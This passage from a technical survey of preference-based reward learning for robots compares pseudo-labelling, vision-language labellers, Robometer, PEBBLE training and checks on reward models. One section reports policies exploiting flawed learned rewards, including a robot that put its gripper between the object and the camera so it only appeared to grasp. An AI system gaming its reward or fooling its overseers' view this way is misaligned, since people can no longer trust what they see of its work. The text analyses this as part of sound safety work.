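3. For each person, it multiplies the probabilities that each reward model gives to that person's labels, and assigns the person to the model with the highest result, after allowing for any difference in the groups' assumed sizes.
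4. It retrains each reward model on its own group's labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that a group of one or two people doesn't distort its model. It then repeats the assignment.

If one reward model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to a person's three labels, and another assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the products are 0.336 and 0.12. With equally large groups, the person belongs to the first model's group with probability 0.336/(0.336 + 0.12) = 0.74. More labels make the assignment much clearer, because an average advantage of 10% per label grows to a factor of 117 over 50 labels.

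Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users, each of whom weighed three qualities differently, such as stability, direction and speed. Each user gave 50 or 100 labels, depending on the robot. With the users sorted into five groups, each reward model could learn from about 300 labels on average, instead of the 50 from a single user. PREC recovered groups of similar users better than the other methods, especially when there were many groups. With five groups, it scored 0.54 on a measure of how well separated the groups are, where 1 is the best possible score, and the next best method scored 0.27. With two groups, the difference was negligible (0.64 and 0.62).

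They then measured how well the finished policies suited the users, who were all simulated. Without label errors, using three or five groups gave better results on all four simulated robots than either a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user, both on average and for the least satisfied 30%. To add errors, they applied one of B-Pref's five faults to each label, chosen at random and adapted to good-or-bad answers. This changed 16% or 28% of the labels, but the advantage of using groups largely remained.

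Grouping assumes that tastes fall into a few clusters, that they stay the same from one query to the next, and that the segments people label reveal them. If nobody sees a segment in which the robot moves fast, people who disagree about speed will end up in the same group. The designer must also choose the number of groups, K, and a person whose taste lies between two groups gets a policy made for people with different tastes.

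Whether to invert a person's answers or give them their own group depends on why they differ, and a few well-chosen queries can help to find out. For example, a query can compare a window the robot closed fully with one that never moved, because people who want speed and people who want gentleness should both choose the closed window. Someone who repeatedly chooses the open one has probably misunderstood the question, while someone who answers these queries correctly but keeps preferring the slower arm in others probably has a real preference for slow movement.

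## Adding labels that no person gave

After a person has answered ten or a hundred queries, thousands of pairs in the robot's recordings remain unjudged. A program can infer answers for some of them and train the reward model on these pseudo-labels as well as the real ones. Pseudo-labels take no human time, but they can only reflect the person's few answers and any other data or models the program uses. If these sources are misleading, the program repeats the same mistake across thousands of pairs, and the wrong pseudo-labels can outweigh the person's answers in training.

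### A reward model that labels its own data

SURF, which Jongjin Park and colleagues published in 2022, fits a reward model to the human labels and then uses that model to generate pseudo-labels for pairs of clips that no person has judged. If the predicted probability that one clip is better exceeds a threshold such as 0.99, SURF labels that clip as preferred and adds the pair to the training data. It leaves out pairs with less certain predictions.

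SURF also makes new pairs by cutting a shorter stretch out of each segment in a labelled pair and keeping the person's answer. A segment of 100 steps contains 37 different stretches of 64 steps, so one labelled pair can produce 1,369 cropped pairs. Training on them makes the reward model less sensitive to where a segment starts. However, a crop can leave out what the person based their answer on, such as a gripper shutting a window in the last ten steps.

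Under the Bradley-Terry model, a threshold of 0.99 only requires a gap of 4.6 between the two totals. The reward model can produce such gaps by enlarging all its scores, and training on a few consistent labels tends to enlarge them. High confidence after ten labels is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right.

Suppose the reward model has wrongly learned to reward the arm for being near the handle. It scores a clip of an arm idling there 5 higher than a clip of an arm nudging the window from further away. The predicted probability that the idling clip is preferred is then 0.993, so the program records that preference as a pseudo-label. Training on this pseudo-label widens the gap in scores, but only slightly, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.0067. For a human label with the opposite preference, the magnitude is 0.9933, so it takes about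 148 such pseudo-labels to cancel one human label. 10,000 pseudo-labels can therefore easily outweigh ten human labels.

Luu and colleagues call this confirmation bias and think it explains some of SURF's results in their offline tests with ten labels. Adding SURF's pseudo-labels lowered the score on two datasets of a one-legged hopping robot, from 36.5 to 9.3 on one and from 89.1 to 65.5 on the other. On one dataset of a two-legged walker, adding them raised the score from 32.4 to 64.9.

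### Treating poor behaviour as low reward

Some behaviour is so likely to be bad that a program can label it without a reward model. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, let a simulated robot move at random for 50,000 steps and give every step the lowest reward the task allows, so the labels are numbers for single steps instead of preferences between clips. The method has two phases, and both run before the first query.

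1. The reward model trains to output the minimum reward for each of the 50,000 steps, by minimising the squared error.
2. The program adds the same steps to the policy's stored experience. The policy trains on them while the robot gathers new behaviour, and the first queries come from this new behaviour. The person therefore doesn't spend answers on random movements that already have a low score.

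A fixed rule assigns these labels, so a wrong label doesn't lead to more wrong labels, as it can in SURF. Some labels will still be wrong, because an arm moving at random may bump a door shut. Pre-training then lowers the reward for shutting the door until human labels raise it again. The method assumes that every step's true reward is close to the minimum, which nobody can check without knowing the true reward.

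Muslimani and Taylor added their method to PEBBLE, SURF and two other preference methods and tested each on nine simulated tasks with scripted labels. It significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. Counting either improvement gave each combination two chances to show a significant gain, but luck alone would produce only a few such results. The poor behaviour could also come from a related task. In three tests, including one that used drawer-opening data for a door task, steps from partly trained policies worked about as well as data from the new task.

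They also ran a study in which 16 people taught a simulated pendulum to swing upright using 40 preferences, or a pole on a cart to do so using 48. Each person taught one policy with the new method and one with PEBBLE. On both tasks, the new method was significantly better in either final performance or learning speed. The tasks were simple, with no objects to handle, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. Even so, most methods get less human testing. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their method on anyone besides the authors.

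### Matching new clips to labelled ones

A reward model can learn from random movement what bad behaviour looks like, but not which of two purposeful clips is better. Luu and colleagues' method, Video-based Optimal Transport Preference (VOTP), infers which is better from how closely each clip resembles clips a person has already judged. Like Liu and colleagues' method for transferring labels between tasks, VOTP uses optimal transport, but it can compare labelled and unlabelled clips directly because both show the same robot doing the same task.

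1. A video model called S3D, pre-trained on videos of people doing everyday activities, turns each clip into a list of numbers. Clips that look and move alike should get similar lists.
2. The program takes all the labelled clips, 20 of them if there are ten labelled pairs, and one unjudged pair, X and Y. It divides each labelled clip between X and Y so that the total distance is as small as possible, with X and Y each receiving half of the total.
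3. It computes a score from how the preferred and rejected clips were divided. If the preferred clips went mostly to X and the rejected ones mostly to Y, then X is probably better.
4. If the score is far enough from zero, the program records a pseudo-label. Otherwise it drops the pair.

Give each of the N labelled clips a weight of 1/N, and write μ_iX for the part of clip i's weight that goes to X. With d for the distance between two clips' lists, the second step minimises

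$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( d(i,X)\,\mu_{iX} + d(i,Y)\,\mu_{iY} \right)$$

Let w_k be the preferred clip in labelled pair k and l_k the rejected one, and let n be the number of labelled pairs, leaving out ties. The score, with its sign chosen so that positive values favour X, is

$$S = \frac{N^2}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \mu_{w_k X}\,\mu_{l_k Y} - \mu_{w_k Y}\,\mu_{l_k X} \right)$$

The first product is large when the preferred clip resembles X and the rejected clip resembles Y, and the second is large when the preferred clip resembles Y and the rejected clip resembles X.

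Here is an example with two labelled pairs, so each of the four clips has a weight of 0.25.

| Labelled clip | Weight matched to X | Weight matched to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, preferred | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pair 1, rejected | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Pair 2, preferred | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pair 2, rejected | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Pair 1 contributes 0.20 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0375, and pair 2 contributes 0.15 × 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0125. Their sum is 0.05, which multiplied by 16/2 gives a score of 0.4. Luu and colleagues used thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45 on Meta-World. The program would record X as preferred with a threshold of 0.35, but would drop the pair with a threshold of 0.45.

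When the program matches one unjudged pair at a time, as in the paper's experiments, the score simplifies to an average over the labelled pairs. Each labelled pair contributes the share of its preferred clip that went to X minus the share of its rejected clip that went to X. In the example, the differences are 80% − 20% = 0.6 and 60% − 40% = 0.2, so the score is 0.4.

Because X and Y must each receive half of the weight, the match compares the two clips with each other. If both show an idle arm, the exact solution might send all the preferred clips to X because of a tiny difference. The program instead uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast approximation that favours even divisions. If X and Y are almost equally far from every labelled clip, the algorithm splits each labelled clip's weight nearly in half between them, so the score stays near zero and the threshold removes the pair.

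One wrong human label does limited damage here. With ten labelled pairs, a pair with a difference of 0.6 adds 0.06 to the score. If the person mislabelled that pair, it subtracts 0.06 instead, and a score that should have been 0.4 falls to 0.28. The program then drops the unlabelled pair instead of labelling it wrongly. Weaknesses in the video model are more serious. If S3D gives nearly the same numbers to a gripper that touches the handle and one that just misses it, even ten correct labels can't separate the two, and the resulting errors affect every pair that depends on that difference.

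Luu and colleagues also found that optimal transport produced better policies than two simpler ways of using resemblance, which gave each new pair the label of the most similar labelled pair or compared it with the average preferred and rejected clip. Altering the lighting, textures or background only in the clips that no person had judged made little difference. Average success on two tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without any changes.

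### What ten labels achieved

Luu and colleagues compared the methods offline on four locomotion datasets and four Meta-World tasks, with ten labels for each dataset or task. VOTP drew its pseudo-labels from 10,000 unjudged pairs per locomotion dataset and 50,000 per Meta-World task. A scripted teacher gave the labels for everything except one hopping dataset, which used human labels. The table shows average scores for locomotion, where 100 is roughly expert level, and success rates for Meta-World.

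| Reward for training the policy | Locomotion | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | 50.4 | 51.4% |
| Learned from the ten labelled pairs alone | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| SURF | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| LiRE | 83.2 | 64.0% |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| Ground-truth reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

(The figures for SURF and LiRE are the averages that Luu and colleagues print. Their scores for the separate tasks give 60.7 and 49.0% for SURF and 84.9 for LiRE on locomotion.)

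VOTP came close to the ground-truth reward in both groups. On Meta-World, however, a policy trained with no reward information (top row) succeeded in 51.4% of attempts, another example of the survival instinct of offline training. The reward model fitted to ten labels did worse than this, and SURF only brought success back to about the same level. The zero reward is therefore the better baseline for Meta-World, and VOTP's gain over it is about 16 percentage points, compared with 37 over the labelled pairs alone. On locomotion, where a zero reward scored 50.4, VOTP's gain over it is much larger.

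LiRE, the ranked-list method of Choi and colleagues, reached 64.0% on Meta-World without inferring labels for unjudged clips. The difference between LiRE and VOTP is well within the spread between runs. On these tasks, getting more information from the ten human answers helped almost as much as adding thousands of pseudo-labels.

The accuracy of the pseudo-labels helps explain where VOTP worked. The labels agreed with the ground-truth reward 90% to 99% of the time on three locomotion datasets and 93% to 97% on three of the Meta-World tasks. On the task of sweeping a puck into a hole, they agreed only 67% of the time, and VOTP's policy succeeded less often than LiRE's (58% against 64%).

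Luu and colleagues also repeated the tests with labels from people. On Meta-World, four people without a robotics background gave the labels, and success averaged 67.2%, practically the same as with scripted labels. On one walking dataset, however, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, below the 100.7 obtained with a zero reward.

Anyone using VOTP also has to choose a score threshold for keeping pseudo-labels. A higher threshold makes the pseudo-labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Luu and colleagues tuned it separately for locomotion and Meta-World. Someone with ten labels and no ground-truth reward can work out the possible thresholds from the range of scores, but has little evidence for which one is best.

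The test on a real robot used human labels. Someone steered a Sawyer arm by keyboard through 40 or 50 attempts at each of two tasks, about half of them successful. A person then labelled five pairs for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP also used 2,000 unlabelled pairs for the banana task and 3,000 for the drawer task. With VOTP, the arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. With the labelled pairs alone, it succeeded in five of ten attempts on each task. With plain imitation of the recorded attempts, it lifted the banana in two of ten and opened the drawer in four of ten.

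Ten attempts per task are too few to tell whether one policy is better than another. If two policies were equally good, a gap as large as eight against five would still appear about a third of the time. The learned rewards offer some further support. In a failed attempt at the banana task, the reward model fitted to the labelled pairs alone kept giving high scores after the attempt went wrong, while VOTP's scores stayed low.

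### Vision-language models as labellers

RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang and colleagues published in 2024, needs no human preferences for the task, only a person's description of the goal, such as "open the drawer". The program gives a vision-language model an image from each of two clips and prompts it to choose the one closer to the goal. If the model reports no difference, the program skips the pair. It then trains an ordinary reward model on the remaining answers.

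The labels are often wrong. Huang and colleagues, who developed TREND, measured error rates of up to 40% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and considered such labels unusable without filtering.

A more recent test gave no better results. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave RL-VLM-F's questions to GPT-5 mini, using 500 pairs from each of six collections of real robot videos. Its answers were right 55.5% of the time when the two videos showed better and worse attempts at the same task, and 65.1% of the time when they showed different tasks and it only had to pick the one that matched the instruction.

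These figures probably understate what such labellers can do. The test seems to count replies of "no difference" as wrong, whereas RL-VLM-F would skip those pairs. The model also saw only the last frame of each video, so it could not tell whether the robot had dropped something on the way. GPT-5 mini is a small model from August 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how well the larger models of 2026 would do.

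A program can collect thousands of these labels, which can make up for their poor quality if their errors are independent. A label that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03 bits of information, so about 34 such labels would together provide as much information as one certain answer. But a model that mistakes a gripper beside the handle for one that holds it will probably make the same mistake in every similar image, so collecting more labels would repeat the error.

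### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

A program can combine model and human labels by having a model label most queries and sending the doubtful ones to a person. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) do this with PrefVLM in *Preference VLM*.

1. A vision-language model turns the task description and each camera image into lists of numbers. The cosine similarity between the two serves as a rough reward for that image, and the program labels the clip with the higher total as preferred.
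2. As in RIME, the program keeps labels with a low loss and reverses those with a very high one.
3. From the labels in between, it picks pairs at random and asks a person about as many as the label budget allows.
4. The human answers train the reward model and also two small layers on top of the vision-language model, whose original weights stay frozen. These layers train on unlabelled data too, by predicting which action led from one image to the next.

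Ghosh and colleagues report that PrefVLM matched or outperformed existing preference methods on five robot-arm tasks with as few as half the human labels. This reduction is modest compared with that of VOTP, which uses ten labels, but PrefVLM works online, where the robot keeps producing new behaviour that needs labels.

Reversing a label is less risky here than in RIME, because the label came from a vision-language model instead of a person. But people never see the pairs that both this model and the reward model get wrong, and ensembles that select queries have the same problem. People also don't see the pairs on which the two models disagree most, because the method reverses those labels automatically. A human label for those pairs could show that the reward model is wrong.

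### Robometer, a reward model for many robots

General vision-language models are trained on few failed robot attempts, which may be one reason they judge such attempts badly. Liang and colleagues trained a model, Robometer, specifically to judge robot attempts. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with four billion parameters, and trained it on more than a million recorded trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. Given an instruction, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed at every frame of a video, and it can also predict which of two videos carries out the instruction better.

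The training loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}}$$

- L_pref is the cross-entropy loss on which of two videos is better. The model looks at both together, whereas a Bradley-Terry model scores each one separately.
- L_prog trains the progress estimate on successful videos. If a video has eight frames, the targets are 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. The model spreads its estimate over ten levels of progress, and the loss is the cross-entropy against the target.
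- L_succ trains a yes-or-no prediction at each frame of whether the task is complete.

Progress targets make sense only for successful attempts, because it is hard to say how far a failed attempt had got at each moment. Comparisons let the model learn from failures too, and a program builds them in three ways. It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one. It pairs a video that matches the instruction with a video of another task. It also plays part of a successful video backwards, so that an opening drawer appears to close, and marks the forward version as better.

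None of these comparisons required a person to answer a query, but people recorded most of the successful attempts and gave the partial scores in one of the datasets. Liang and colleagues also watched ten videos from each source to find where the task actually ended, which took about two minutes per source.

To see what the comparisons add, they trained versions without them and tested all versions on videos from scenes that none had trained on. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if right and wrong orders are equally common.

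| Training | Ranking (Kendall's τ) | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The version without comparisons was almost as good as the full model at giving rising scores to successful videos. It had mostly learned to raise scores over time, whatever the outcome, and the comparisons corrected this. RoboReward, an earlier general reward model, reached 0.50 on the same ranking test. When Liang and colleagues replaced the joint comparison of two videos with a Bradley-Terry loss, Robometer's result on this test fell to 0.33.

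On the pairs that GPT-5 mini had judged, Robometer was right 82.5% of the time about better and worse attempts and 97.6% of the time about different tasks. It also worked as a reward on a real Franka arm, without any new labels. A pre-trained policy moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. During practice, a person only had to reset the scene.

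These results suggest that for an ordinary task with a clear goal, a general reward model may make preference labels unnecessary. They don't cover preferences about how the robot does the task. The automatic comparisons mostly separate success from failure and the right task from the wrong one, so the model can't learn from them that one person wants the window shut gently and another wants it shut fast. Robometer also can't detect contact forces, and it processes only eight frames at a time.

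### Adapting a general model with few labels

A few human answers might add the missing preferences to a model like Robometer, but there is little evidence for this. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on a dataset of robot failures and corrections, which raised its ranking score on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. Training only low-rank additions to the weights, the technique behind FLoRA, raised it to 0.79. The original Qwen model reached no more than 0.10 with the same data, so Robometer's earlier training helped. But the dataset had about 11,000 trajectories, so these results are weak evidence of what 50 preference labels would do.

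The most similar tests with fewer labels started from general vision-language models rather than models already trained to evaluate robots. PrefVLM trains its two added layers partly on human preferences. In CLIFT, Chen and colleagues used 100 human choices to select among GPT-5.5's scores.

A small set of human labels can at least show whether a labeller is good enough to use. Suppose Robometer or a vision-language model agrees with 41 of a person's 50 answers. Its true rate of agreement with that person is probably between 69% and 90%, which is well above chance. If it agrees with 8 of 10 answers, the range is 49% to 94%, so it could still be guessing. The check is valid only if the labeller hasn't trained on those answers. VOTP can meet this condition without extra labels by leaving out each labelled pair in turn and predicting its answer from the others.

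## Training the policy and checking the reward

The robot trains on a reward model that is partly wrong, wherever the labels come from. The training procedure determines how much robot time each label requires and how soon errors in the reward model show up in the robot's behaviour, where a person can still correct them.

### PEBBLE's procedure, in order

Most of the online methods above are modifications of PEBBLE, which begins before anyone has answered a query. An untrained arm only twitches, and a person comparing two twitching arms has little to say. Lee and colleagues therefore let the robot explore first, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

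$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \|s - s^{(k)}\|$$

Here s^(k) is the k-th nearest of the states the robot has already stored. The reward is −0.69 if that neighbour is 0.5 away and −4.61 if it is 0.01 away. The policy therefore learns to visit a wide range of the states it can reach, so the first clips differ from one another.

The labelled part of training uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018. It trains two kinds of network, a policy π and a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. For a stored step that led from s to s′, the critic trains towards the target

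$$y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\left(Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right)$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The rest is the critic's estimate for the next state, with a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping the actions varied. The policy then shifts towards actions with high critic values. Because a′ is an action the current policy would choose, the stored step can come from any earlier policy, which makes the algorithm "off-policy". Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh behaviour and then discard it.

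When the reward model changes, the scores stored with old steps go out of date. Suppose the store holds 100,000 steps, and an early reward model gave an arm idling beside the handle 0.8 per step. Retraining on new labels lowers that to 0.1. If the old scores stay in the store, 91% of the stored scores are still out of date after another 10,000 steps, and a training batch of 512 steps contains about 465 of them. Lee and colleagues avoid this by rescoring every stored step each time they refit the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh avoid it by scoring steps only when they are drawn for a training batch. They also return the reward model to its pre-trained weights at each session.

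Rescoring saves robot time because the policy can unlearn the idling without the arm having to move. It does not directly save labels, since the reward model is trained on the same answers whether it scores old steps or new ones. A laboratory with unlimited robot time could empty the store, record 100,000 fresh steps and lose nothing. But if labelling sessions come at fixed intervals, a policy that adapts faster produces better behaviour for the next session, which may make the answers more useful.

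Lee and colleagues tested the two additions on four-legged walking with 1,400 scripted labels. Rescoring improved performance a lot, and adding the exploration phase made learning faster and the final result better. The exploration phase is less helpful for robot arms. Hejna and Sadigh found little benefit there and suggest that a running robot can quickly visit enough of its possible states, whereas an arm has to reach an object and then do something with it, which a random search for novelty seldom achieves. Cao and colleagues also left the phase out of their experiments.

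### How often to ask and when to stop

With a fixed label budget, the remaining choice is how to spread the sessions over training. The last column below is the number of sessions times the interval between them.

| Experiment | Labels per session | Steps between sessions | Total labels | Labels end near step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window, scripted (Hejna and Sadigh) | 8 | 5,000 | 200 | 125,000 |
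| Close window, person (Hejna and Sadigh) | 8 | 10,000 | 64 | 80,000 |
| Reacher, person (Hejna and Sadigh) | 8 | 20,000 | 48 | 120,000 |
| Close window, scripted (Ni and colleagues) | 5 | 5,000 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Open door, scripted (Ni and colleagues) | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

If labelling sessions are too close together, the policy hardly changes between them and the new clips resemble the old ones. If they are far apart, the robot trains for a long time on a reward that a few answers could have corrected. Hejna and Sadigh chose longer intervals when people gave the answers, because people make mistakes. They wanted the store to fill with behaviour produced by training on the current reward model, so that the model's errors would be visible at the next session.

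They also varied the query schedule on a simulated cheetah that had to run at a set speed, asking 3, 5 or 10 scripted queries every 5,000 steps. Their pre-trained method converged after about 100 labels in all three cases, which at those rates takes roughly 165,000, 100,000 and 50,000 steps. Asking faster therefore saved robot time without changing the number of labels needed. This was an easy case, with ten earlier tasks that differed only in speed. The schedule would probably matter more without pre-training.

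Policy training normally continues after the last preference label is collected. In the experiments of Ni and colleagues, all the labels were in by step 500,000. Over the next 500,000 steps, the average success rate of PEBBLE with SENIOR rose from 76% to 86%, while that of plain PEBBLE rose only from 48% to 53%. A fixed reward model gives the policy a steady target, but further policy training can't correct the reward model's errors. It can also make their effects worse, because the policy has more time to find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and nobody is watching for it. Someone with 64 labels would do well to keep the last eight until the policy has nearly finished training, and to use them on its behaviour at that point.

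### Where to explore

Once labels arrive, a policy that only maximises the learned reward tends to repeat whatever already scores well, and the person sees the same behaviour session after session. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for steps on which the reward models disagree. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and gives the policy

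$$r^{\text{total}} = \bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\, r_{\text{std}}(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

where r̄ is the mean of the three scores and r_std their standard deviation. For scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33. Ni and colleagues ran RUNE with β₀ = 0.05, which makes the bonus 0.016 at the start. With ρ = 0.0001, one of the rates they list, it halves about every 6,900 steps. The bonus therefore matters mostly early on, and where the mean scores are close.

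The table shows RUNE's success rates with scripted labels on four of the Meta-World tasks tested, each with a full and a halved budget.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Sweep into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
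| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |

On each of these four tasks, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. The saving is modest, given that both methods used far more labels than a person would have the patience to provide, and each row covers only five runs. PEBBLE's 80% at sweeping with 10,000 labels has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so a single run may account for the gap to RUNE's 100%.

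With 250 to 1,000 labels, the advantage is smaller and less consistent. In Ni and colleagues' tests on six tasks, RUNE averaged 60% and PEBBLE 53%. RUNE was much better at opening a window (60% against 20%) and much worse at locking a door (54% against 82%), although the two methods also chose their queries differently. Three reward models trained on few labels may disagree almost everywhere, including in parts of the workspace irrelevant to the task. Ni and colleagues plotted the gripper's positions during training on the door-locking task and found that RUNE did not noticeably explore the area around the lock.

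SENIOR's bonus tries to keep the exploration near the task. It compares two densities of gripper positions:

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_P(p)}{\hat f_E(p)}$$

The density f̂_P is estimated from the preference data and represents positions that people favour, while f̂_E is estimated from the robot's recent experience. The ratio f̂_P/f̂_E is 4 for a position near the lock with densities 2 and 0.5, and 0.5 for a far corner with densities 0.1 and 0.2. The program rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the learned reward with a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays as in RUNE. By 200,000 steps, the gripper was moving mostly around the lock.

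A bonus based on what people have already favoured can't lead the robot to a good position that no labelled clip contains. RUNE's disagreement bonus might be better for finding such positions. Both bonuses also need a decay rate. Ni and colleagues tried three rates for theirs and reported the best result, which would be harder to identify without a ground-truth reward.

### Training without a reward model

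Some offline methods skip the reward model and train the policy, or its critic, directly on the labels. They have fewer networks to fit and one fewer source of error.

Hejna and Sadigh's *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) keeps only a critic and works out what reward it implies. If V(s′) is the value of the state that follows, the implied reward is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

With Q = 5, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 4.5, the implied reward Q − γV(s′) is 0.545. Training adjusts the critic so that the implied rewards fit the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, and also moves it towards the values of the best policy. On robotics benchmarks, the method performed about as well as baselines with two to ten times as many parameters. Its main limitation is that the implied reward and the policy both keep changing during training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than with a fixed reward.

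Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) also trains the policy without a critic. It assumes that people judge how close each action is to the best one available, and it replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model with the policy's log-probabilities. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more probable relative to those in the rejected one. Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) instead measures how far the policy's actions are from the actions in each clip, and trains the policy to be closer to the preferred clip.

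Luu and colleagues ran all three with ten labels alongside VOTP, their own method, which infers extra labels. They conclude that explicit reward models are more robust when labels are scarce. The plain reward model is the fairest test of that conclusion because it had the same ten labels and no others.

| Method | Locomotion score | Meta-World success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Preference Learning | 46.4 | 42.4% |
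| CPL | 26.8 | 42.4% |
| DPPO | 58.7 | 39.6% |
| Reward model from ten labels | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| Zero reward at every step | 50.4 | 51.4% |

The reward model leads on locomotion and comes last on Meta-World, so the claim holds for only half of the table. The zero-reward results weaken the evidence in both halves. On Meta-World, a zero reward beat all four methods, so their ranking there mostly reflects which one reduced performance least.

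The reward model's lead over DPPO on locomotion comes from the two datasets that include expert movement, where it scored 89.1 and 103.4 against DPPO's 70.1 and 70.2. Training with zero reward gave 100.7 on the second of these, so the high score there is largely due to the offline training algorithm. DPPO did better on the other two datasets, by a wide margin for the hopping robot (59.4 against 36.5) and a narrow one for the walker (35.1 against 32.4).

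The more elaborate reward-model methods give some support to Luu and colleagues' conclusion, since SURF, LiRE and VOTP reached 51% to 68% on Meta-World. But these methods add inferred labels or extract more information from each answer, and the table has no version of CPL or DPPO with the same additions. APPO, which also learns a reward model, is a counterexample. It treats training as a game between the policy and a model of the robot's surroundings, and it scored only 21.5 on locomotion, below all three direct methods.

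With ten labels, supplementing them matters more than choosing between an explicit reward model and a direct method. A better reason to keep the reward model is that people can examine it before the robot moves. CPL and DPPO produce only a policy, so people have to run it to find out what it learned.

### How a policy exploits a wrong reward

A reward model fitted to few labels scores some behaviours too high and others too low. Because training pushes the policy towards higher scores, the policy tends to learn behaviours that the model scores too high.

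A reward model that is adequate for a policy that considers few options can be poor for one that searches widely. Suppose one good behaviour has a true reward of 1, 1,000 useless ones have a true reward of 0, and the reward model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model ranks the good behaviour above a randomly chosen useless one 92% of the time. But the highest score among the 1,000 useless behaviours averages 1.6, and the good one scores highest overall only about one time in eight. With ten useless behaviours, it would score highest about two times in three.

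A real reward model gives similar behaviours similar scores, so its errors aren't random in this way but cover whole regions. The policy only has to reach one of these regions once to learn to stay there. Limiting the scores helps less than one might expect. Liang, Shu and colleagues keep every step's reward between −1 and 1, but an arm that stays in an overrated position can still collect up to 1 at every step, for a discounted total of up to 100 when γ = 0.99.

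There are few clear cases of robots exploiting a learned reward. The faulty reward in Lee and colleagues' one-legged walker, often cited as an example of reward exploitation, was hand-written. The closest match is Marta and colleagues' simulated drawer task, where a reward model fine-tuned on 200 labels could lead the arm to push against the table instead of closing the drawer.

In Luu and colleagues' banana task, the reward model gave high scores to part of a failed attempt. This shows that the reward model made an error, but not that the policy exploited it.

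A policy can also exploit the person's view of the scene. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of work by Christiano and colleagues described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. More labels from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior. The team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

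### Four checks, and what each can miss

The checks below go from cheapest to most expensive. All of them need some human judgement that the reward model did not train on.

A reward model is usually checked by its label accuracy on held-out queries, meaning queries not used in training. In practice, this measures agreement with the person, because a new task has no ground-truth reward. If the model gets 40 of 50 queries right, its true accuracy is probably between 67% and 89%. If it gets 16 of 20 right, the range is 58% to 92%, which is too wide to distinguish a useful model from a nearly useless one.

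Holding out 50 of 100 labels for testing leaves only half for training. Instead, the model can predict each session's answers before it trains on them, so that every label after the first session is used for testing and then for training. With 64 labels in sessions of eight, this gives 56 test predictions. These predictions measure the accuracy of the intermediate models, which were weaker than the final one.

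Agreement with the training labels can't replace agreement with held-out labels. Hejna and Sadigh train the reward model until it fits 95% of its training labels, so a training accuracy near 95% follows from their stopping rule. Accuracy on queries chosen by disagreement also understates accuracy on ordinary pairs, so it helps to record accuracy on random pairs separately. If clips from one recorded attempt appear in both training and test pairs, test accuracy will be too high.

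Even an accurate figure applies only to behaviour like that in the queries. In the example above, the figure was 92%, but the policy usually chose something useless. If the gripper is near the handle in every preferred clip, the held-out pairs share that coincidence, so testing on them won't detect causal confusion.

One way to check a reward model is to compare its total rewards for five successful attempts and five failed ones, all equally long. If the rewards were unrelated to success, all five successes would outrank all five failures only once in 252 times, so even ten attempts are informative. The most useful failures are near misses, such as an arm idling beside the handle or a window left slightly open.

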